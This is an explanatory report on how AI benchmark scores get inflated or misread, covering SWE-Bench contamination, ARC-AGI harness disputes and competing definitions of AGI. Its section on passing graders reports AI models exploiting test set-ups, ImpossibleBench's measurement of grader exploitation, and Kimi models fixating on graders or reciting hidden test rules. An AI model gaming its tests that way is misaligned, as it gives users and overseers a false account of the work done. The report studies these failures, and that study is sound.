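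The company then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. Each could reproduce some original repairs or task descriptions word for word. Because GPT-5 gave them hints and tried up to 15 times per task, the test shows that the models had been exposed to some of the material but not how much this had raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that its staff, working with AI agents, judged 27% of the tasks to be broken, while outside engineers judged 34% to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another full audit, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis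 had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The best model scored 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. It may have guessed or memorized what the hidden tests required. Some of the tests also accepted incomplete repairs.

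Fixing a benchmark can reveal both hidden ability and false passes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. After its team fixed the faulty tasks, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old version had lost its record of the right answers and was accepting wrong ones.

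### Passing the grader without doing the task

An automatic grader checks only what its tests cover, so a system can pass after missing part of what the user asked for or taking a shortcut. This problem is worse for long programs, which contain more behaviour that the tests don't cover. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI found that inadequate tests were the main problem in 9.4% of its tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. These figures show how often a system could pass with incomplete work. Systems may actually do so much less often.

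It is harder to say how often AI systems exploit their tests. The evaluation group METR has described leading models that exploited the test set-up instead of completing the task, but *EvalSafetyGap* stresses that these examples arose under particular conditions and don't give a general rate. The *ImpossibleBench* tests were built to measure how readily AI agents exploit a grader. The name suggests that the tasks can't be completed honestly, so any pass must come from a shortcut.

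Some models seem to focus heavily on graders. When the biology software company LatchBio ran Kimi K3 on its own benchmarks, the model kept referring to a grader, even when there wasn't one, and spent a lot of time working out what the question writer wanted. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which draws on 2,544 runs, also reports that the model did worse at biology than the company had expected from the model's coding scores. A model can think about a grader without exploiting it, just as a student can wonder what the examiner wants and still answer honestly.

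Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have learned some graders' rules before being tested. One task in Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the model was asked to list its instructions, it gave the limits that the hidden tests use for all four voices. This could have been a good guess, since choral textbooks give standard ranges. But the model also stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with only one for the older Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

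A simple check is to change the task so that it contradicts the old rule. In an earlier audit that the same study describes, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule after such a change. A person who had merely guessed what the examiner wanted would have followed the new instructions.

### Why saturation doesn't show gaming

With so many ways to inflate a score, it is tempting to suspect any benchmark on which all the best systems do well. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the uncertainty in that gap:

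*S* = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

*S* is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them becomes large relative to the noise. The researchers call an *S* of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the noise. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. Their method gives an *S* of 0.94, which is very high, but counting all 1,000 questions would give 0.13, which is low. When the researchers counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The claim that some benchmarks are clearly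 more saturated than others is therefore safer than the claim that half of them are saturated.

The index also doesn't show how the models got their scores. Five models that all have the ability being tested will have similar scores, and so will five that have all memorised the answers. Five weak models can also all score around 20%, which the researchers call stagnation when nothing suggests that scores have reached the test's ceiling.

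Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, show why saturation is to be expected even if everyone is honest. In their model, a question's power to separate the leading systems is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading systems, and *z*, from 0 to 1, is how much developers or models know about the question in advance. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. Gaming raises *z*, which makes the question less useful. Even if *z* stays at zero, the question becomes too easy as *c* rises. Two early models might have answered it correctly 40% and 60% of the time, while their successors might do so 98% and 99% of the time.

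Gaming and saturation can also occur separately. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them, yet the leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested did about as well on new problems as on GSM8K. Phi-2 scored far below the top models, but its score was inflated by 6 points.

*EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance, or how much a company might have gained by publishing the best of several scores.

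### The case for tuning and retesting

Developers have good reasons to do much of what inflates scores. At the end of training, a company usually has several candidate models with slightly different strengths and has to choose one to release. Singh and colleagues call this very common and accept that there are valid reasons for private tests. Arena says that helping companies find their best model is part of a good benchmark's purpose. It also says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more models. Singh and colleagues reply that only some companies seem to have known about this policy, since they found no private models from universities.

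Tuning to a test can also teach a model something useful. If a company trains its model on thousands of programming exercises because a benchmark includes programming, the model will probably get better at programming as well as score higher. Tuning the instructions can remove handicaps unrelated to ability. For example, Epoch AI tells models not to change the tests in SWE-bench Verified, because a model that sensibly renamed part of the code would otherwise fail.

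Reruns and exclusions may be equally legitimate. Some tasks fail because a computer is set up wrongly, and a model shouldn't lose marks for that. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. This would raise a score by at most 3.2 points, for a model that would have failed all 16 and passed everything else, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. Comparisons also stay fair when the same tasks are left out for every model, which wouldn't be true if each model's worst results were dropped.

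These are good arguments for tuning and choosing between versions, but not for publishing the score that decided the choice. A company can pick the best of 27 versions on one set of questions and report the winner's score on another. It still gets the better model, and the reported score doesn't include the luck that helped that model win. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena proposed a milder rule, under which a company that has tested more than ten versions at once gets only a provisional score for the model it releases until 2,000 new votes have come in.

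## ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026: a threshold crossed and replaced

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its puzzles use rules that are new to everyone, so a model can't have memorised the answers. He thought that comparing people and machines at chess or video games measured the wrong thing, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a machine as skilled as they like at a single task.

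ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, from the foundation that now runs the benchmark, gives his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Very roughly, his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)].

Priors are what a system knows before it starts, and experience is what it sees while learning. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure. If the first player had already spent years playing a nearly identical game, she may not be, because her priors were larger and she had to generalise less.

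*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency captures everything people mean by the word, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Even on that weaker view, a good test of efficient learning provides some evidence of intelligence. Chollet's definition is also not operational, so he can replace the test without changing the concept.

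### A grid puzzle

The benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real tasks use up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. Here is a much smaller invented one, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty square:

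```
First example         Second example        Test
R . .      . . .      . B .      . . .      B . R      ? ? ?
. . .  ->  . . .      . . .  ->  . B .      R . .  ->  ? ? ?
. . B      R . B      . R .      . R .      . . .      ? ? ?
```

In the first example, red moves from the top row to the bottom. Coloured squares might move down two rows if they can, or they might all go to the bottom row. The second example rules out both possibilities, because blue moves down only one row and stops on top of red. Both examples fit the rule that squares fall until they land on something. In the test grid, the left-hand red therefore falls to the bottom with blue on top of it, and the right-hand red falls to the bottom of its column.

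The puzzle requires some idea of objects and falling, but no language or general knowledge. The next task has a different rule, so remembering this answer doesn't help.

### The 85% line

In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of ready-made grid operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

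In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, worth over $1 million, with a grand prize for reaching 85%. The best entry scored 53.5%. It used test-time training, which adjusts a model during the test. On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. He called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

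o3's higher score, 87.5%, was above the 85% threshold but didn't win the prize, which was for efficient, open-source systems. The test had 100 held-out tasks, so the 95% interval for that score runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the threshold. o3 had also trained on the benchmark's public training tasks, which exist for that purpose, so it had practised the format.

In the same announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize said it would launch a harder version in 2025 and keep the competition going until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%.

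ARC-AGI-2 arrived in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its tasks often combine several rules or apply them in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, to make sure people could solve every one. The average task took people about 300 seconds, up from 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives that score for the publicly released o3. It argues that a system that can't solve ARC-AGI-2 isn't AGI, though solving it wouldn't show that a system is. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%.

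Commercial models then improved quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6 scored 95.0% in September. The foundation suspects that some of the progress came from practice on ARC-style tasks. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the grids appeared only as numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour codes, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

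A private test set offers little protection against this kind of practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model is familiar with the kind of task in the private set, even though it has not seen those exact tasks. The foundation believes that this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour codes show that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not how many points it gained from that. GPT-4o scored only 5%, even though the puzzles had been online since 2019.

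### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The foundation made 25 of the games public and kept the other 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

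The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, but every move counts, including moves made just to see what happens. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system scores

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

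Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. It scores 1, 1/4 and 1/16 on those levels, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / 15 = 11%.

It has finished three-fifths of the game, but the scoring penalises slow learning heavily.

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of each five-level game at the human baseline's pace would have scored 6.7%. In May, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

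ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) set these results against the claim that "Humans score 100%." That figure means that at least two of the ten testers for each game completed it, not that a typical person completes every game. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48%.

Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard for models. The foundation wanted to test reasoning, not perception, but people see a coloured picture, while models receive a text version of 4,096 squares. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation counters that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a better harness, even though it still received the game as text. The model could evidently read that game well enough,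 but this is weak evidence about the other games, and on one of them it scored 0% with or without the harness.

### OpenAI's complaint about the harness

The Duke result shows how much a harness can matter. The foundation took it as a reason to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, because a harness designed by someone who has studied the games contains some of that person's intelligence. As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For the official leaderboard, every model therefore got the same minimal interface and the same short prompt, with an instruction to try to win and a note that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

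In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this interface. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the interface. Models like Sol reason privately before they reply, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 grids at one character per square.

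OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the official leaderboard. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the public games, which are easier. Sol scored higher on those games even with the official harness.

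Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. As The Decoder reports, he still ruled out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but said general settings available to every customer were fair. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

A common interface can put some models at a disadvantage, just as requiring a manual car for every driving test would disadvantage people who learned in an automatic. OpenAI had trained its models to keep their reasoning from one move to the next. The human testers could also remember theirs, so OpenAI's settings probably make for a fairer comparison with people. For comparing companies' models with one another, the common interface has the advantage that no company can hide extra help in it.

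### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games, the 55 it reserves for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the common interface the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

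| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Choosing the best of six makes little difference to the adapter's result, since its lowest score was 96.7%. When both harnesses ran at "max" effort, the gap between them was 36 points.

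Astra scored higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than it did without the adapter at maximum effort, so memory seems to have been the main obstacle. This would also fit the odd result at the bottom of the Standard column, where Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. With none, it possibly reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess from one set of runs.

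The common interface still gave Astra all the information it needed to solve each game, but left the model to decide what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with that. This is reasonable to expect of a very capable system, but it means the benchmark also tests note-taking.

Astra kept unusually good notes, developing a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to win, but says this is now true only of brute-force methods.

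Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports, from an interview with Knoop at the launch, that each run's cost would be capped at $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so the foundation seems to have relaxed the limit.

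### Why 99.9% doesn't compare with 7.8%

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison.

Both the model and the harness changed between the 7.8% and 99.9% scores. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% therefore mistakenly credits the model with all 92 points. ARC Prize's results table makes this mistake easy because it lists 7.78% and 99.95% in one column without naming the harness. Comparing the two models with the adapter would require a score for Sol on the same games, but OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public set.

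A gain of 55 points is still enormous, but it doesn't seem to reflect an equally large gain in general ability. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same as the model it replaced. Chollet could reply that such an index mostly measures skills a model already has, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures how it learns new ones. If that is right, a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a model has improved at everything else.

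OpenAI's launch post, which presented Astra as the start of an AGI era, also changed after publication. According to TNW, Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. Sol's score on a hacking benchmark doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up.

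A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 figure as 98.6%, but the published post gave it as 99.99%. The first figure matches Astra's score at maximum effort and the second is close to its score at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, as companies settle on a final model and harness. OpenAI's revisions fit either explanation, and the company could have made it easier to tell which applied by saying what it had changed and why, as Chen recommends.

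### The results of December 2026

By December several models had nearly perfect scores with an adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with an adapter at 100% but scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the Standard harness at 81.2%. The harness therefore affects which company comes first and whether the benchmark is saturated. The leading models are almost level with adapters but more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness.

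The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants had to publish their code and run their systems without internet access, so they couldn't use the big companies' models. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so the $700,000 grand prize for that benchmark went unclaimed.

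*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboards. It runs an open-source language model inside software built for the contest. In the games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later use. Frieder credits the result to many such choices combined, not to any one of them. The competition thus rewards the purpose-built harnesses that the foundation keeps off its official leaderboard. That makes sense if the prize is meant to encourage engineering and the leaderboard to measure models, but their scores shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

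### Whether the goalposts moved

For people competing for the prize, the target did move in 2025. The foundation kept the 85% threshold but applied it to much harder puzzles. The best entry the year before had scored 53.5%, and the best in 2025 scored 24%. In 2026 the foundation made the prize easier to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed the grand prize to the top scorer even if nobody reached 85%, though this made no difference in the end.

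ARC-AGI-2 was a fairer replacement as a measure of intelligence. It kept Chollet's definition, and ordinary people could still solve the puzzles. The 3% score shows that o3 could work out simple new rules but not complicated ones. It doesn't show that o3's earlier score on the original benchmark didn't reflect real ability, because puzzles that take people ten times as long are not close variants of the old ones.

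With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation named the weakness before a machine passed. *ARC-AGI-2 Overview With François Chollet* (2025) says the foundation was already planning ARC-AGI-3 when it launched ARC-AGI-2, so the new version can't have been a reaction to machines passing ARC-AGI-2. It also says that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a system is AGI. The technical report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions. The foundation says it also made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it broke no promise in September when it said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

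But ARC Prize had drawn a firm conclusion from the failures. In April 2026, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* declared, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If failing was evidence against AGI, passing must be some evidence for it, and at the least it removes that argument. The foundation grants part of this by calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". It had also said that its leaderboard was meant to give the public a sense of how close models were to human-level general intelligence, so readers who took 99.9% to mean "nearly there" were being reasonable.

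ARC-AGI-3's human standard is also higher than "Humans score 100%" suggests. If the average tester scores about 48%, a threshold near 100% would exclude most people. Astra scored above that average, at 62.7%, even with the less favourable Standard harness and on games harder than the public ones. By the test's own measure, it learned these games at least as well as a typical person. This falls well short of showing that Astra can learn anything a person can, because ARC-AGI-3 covers only small games with fixed rules and definite goals, as the foundation itself says.

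The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will concern the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The earlier versions arguably tested what almost any adult can do, but most adults rarely invent anything new to the world. If the new tasks require only the small inventions people manage when a tool breaks, the comparison with people will still be fair. If they require original science, most people would fail them too, and a model's failure would no longer show that it lacks human-level intelligence.

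## AGI defined by scorecard, contract and announcement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is broadly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. ARC Prize says its own benchmark can't show that a system has reached AGI, so someone else has to decide which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. Researchers have drawn up scorecards, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in a contract, and in September 2026 two executives announced that AGI had arrived.

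| | Who decides | On what evidence | Who gains from an early verdict | Who gains from a late verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Researchers, who choose the tasks and weights | Test results | Companies whose models pass | Critics who have said AGI is far off |
| Contract | OpenAI at first, later a panel of experts | Whatever the contract requires | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Announcement | An executive | Whatever the executive cites | Companies that sell models and chips | Critics and competitors |

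### The ten-area scorecard

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this testable, they start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of results on tests of mental ability. It divides human intelligence into broad abilities, which the researchers turn into ten areas worth 10 points each. A system that gets all 100 points is an AGI. This table gives each model's score as a percentage of the points available in each area:

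| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

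Memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as remembering the ending of a user's draft novel from one day to the next. Both models scored zero on this.

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. With the pass mark lowered to 50%, GPT-5 would pass on its average of 57%. It would fail if it had to reach 50% in every area, because it falls short in five, and getting even better at reasoning wouldn't help. Scored by its weakest area, GPT-5 gets 0%, the same as GPT-4, although it did better than GPT-4 in seven areas and worse in none.

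Both rules give the same result at the researchers' threshold of 100%, since a system can average 100% only with full marks in everything. The choice of rule matters when people use the score to say how close a system is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% while suffering from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

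Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the average and the minimum. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas, the formula is

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak areas count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score as *p* approaches minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

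Fourati avoids using the minimum score because it changes only when the weakest area improves. But the stricter values of *p* also make the score depend heavily on the weakest area. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%. With *p* at −1, its score would jump from 0% to 49%, so one modest new ability would seem to take it almost halfway to AGI.

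Zeros cause another difficulty, because when *p* is 0 the formula in effect multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant, which raises that result to 16% for GPT-5. A constant ten times larger would give 20%, so the final score of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than the average is to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support, because percentages on different tests may not be comparable.

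Requiring a minimum score in every area can also exclude people. A deaf professor might score close to zero for auditory processing despite having general intelligence. The 100% threshold is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, not someone with a college degree.

The equal weights are also a choice. GPT-5's average would be 63% if sight, hearing and speed were left out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such choices even when the underlying theory is independent of AI. Psychologists didn't develop the theory to judge machines, but someone had to decide how to adapt their tests and how much weight to give each one.

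GPT-5's score of zero for memory depends on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. We may want to know whether a person who relies on a diary can remember anything without it, but for someone choosing an assistant, the memory of the whole system matters more. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, from harnesses that preserved different amounts of its reasoning, show how much the choice of what to include can change a result.

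The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they don't show whether later models qualify. In October 2025 the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

### Levels, tasks and jobs

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Its levels are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman", and it separates general systems from those built for one task. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the researchers classed ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging AGI", which means they roughly match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

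On this scale, a system can be general without being very good, so the lowest level of AGI already existed by 2023. But the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to measure the human standard. Two testers could follow it faithfully and put the same model on different levels.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten very different tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the two would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. This rule is stricter than averaging scores across the tasks but more lenient than requiring success on all ten. A system can fail two tasks completely, but a third failure puts it below the threshold however well it does on the rest.

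Marcus and Brundage drew up the list of ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Some are ordinary, such as following the plot of a film, but three require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system must complete eight tasks to pass, including at least one of these three. Almost everyone alive would fail, so the test reveals much about a machine only if the machine passes. The list is better suited to settling the bet than to defining AGI, although the two might still argue about whether a book deserved a Pulitzer.

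Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test resembles a trial period in a job. The machine gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom, and a judge designs several days of work for it. For example, it might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

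The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark. The test also doesn't require a machine to seem human, a requirement that led the Loebner contests to reward programs for imitating typing errors. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine must do. A system that could do four jobs in five would have an 80% chance of passing a trial with one job chosen at random, but only an 11% chance of passing ten such trials in a row. Passing one trial, such as a week of call-centre work, is therefore poor evidence that a system meets Ng's definition of AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

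Ng says it would be "a good thing" if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype and make a financial bubble less likely. His preference for that result is a good reason to have someone else choose the jobs in the test, though it doesn't make the test unfair.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the companies' deal excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could use everything until then, so an early decision would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself.

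The charter's definition left much open to dispute, including which work counts and how to tell when a machine outperforms people at it. Developers might also meet the definition without building a general system. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, points out that they could transform the economy by replacing every job, one at a time, with a separate specialised program.

According to later reports, the companies had considered a much simpler test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate $100 billion in profit. Marcus replies that Apple's iPhone passed that test long ago, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject it for the same reason. A laboratory would also fail the test if it built a brilliant general system and gave it away.

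These objections are decisive against using the figure to define AGI, but much weaker against using it to decide when an investor's rights should end. Accountants can check a profit but not whether a machine is generally intelligent, and Microsoft would have had time to earn a return before losing access. The companies could have used the same trigger without calling it AGI.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal to require a panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American reported that Microsoft would have rights to "post-AGI" models until 2032 in any case, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. The change took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but it was unclear what test the experts would use.

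That arrangement lasted six months. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 27 April 2026, set out new terms that don't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Malik (2026) reported the loss of exclusive rights again in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

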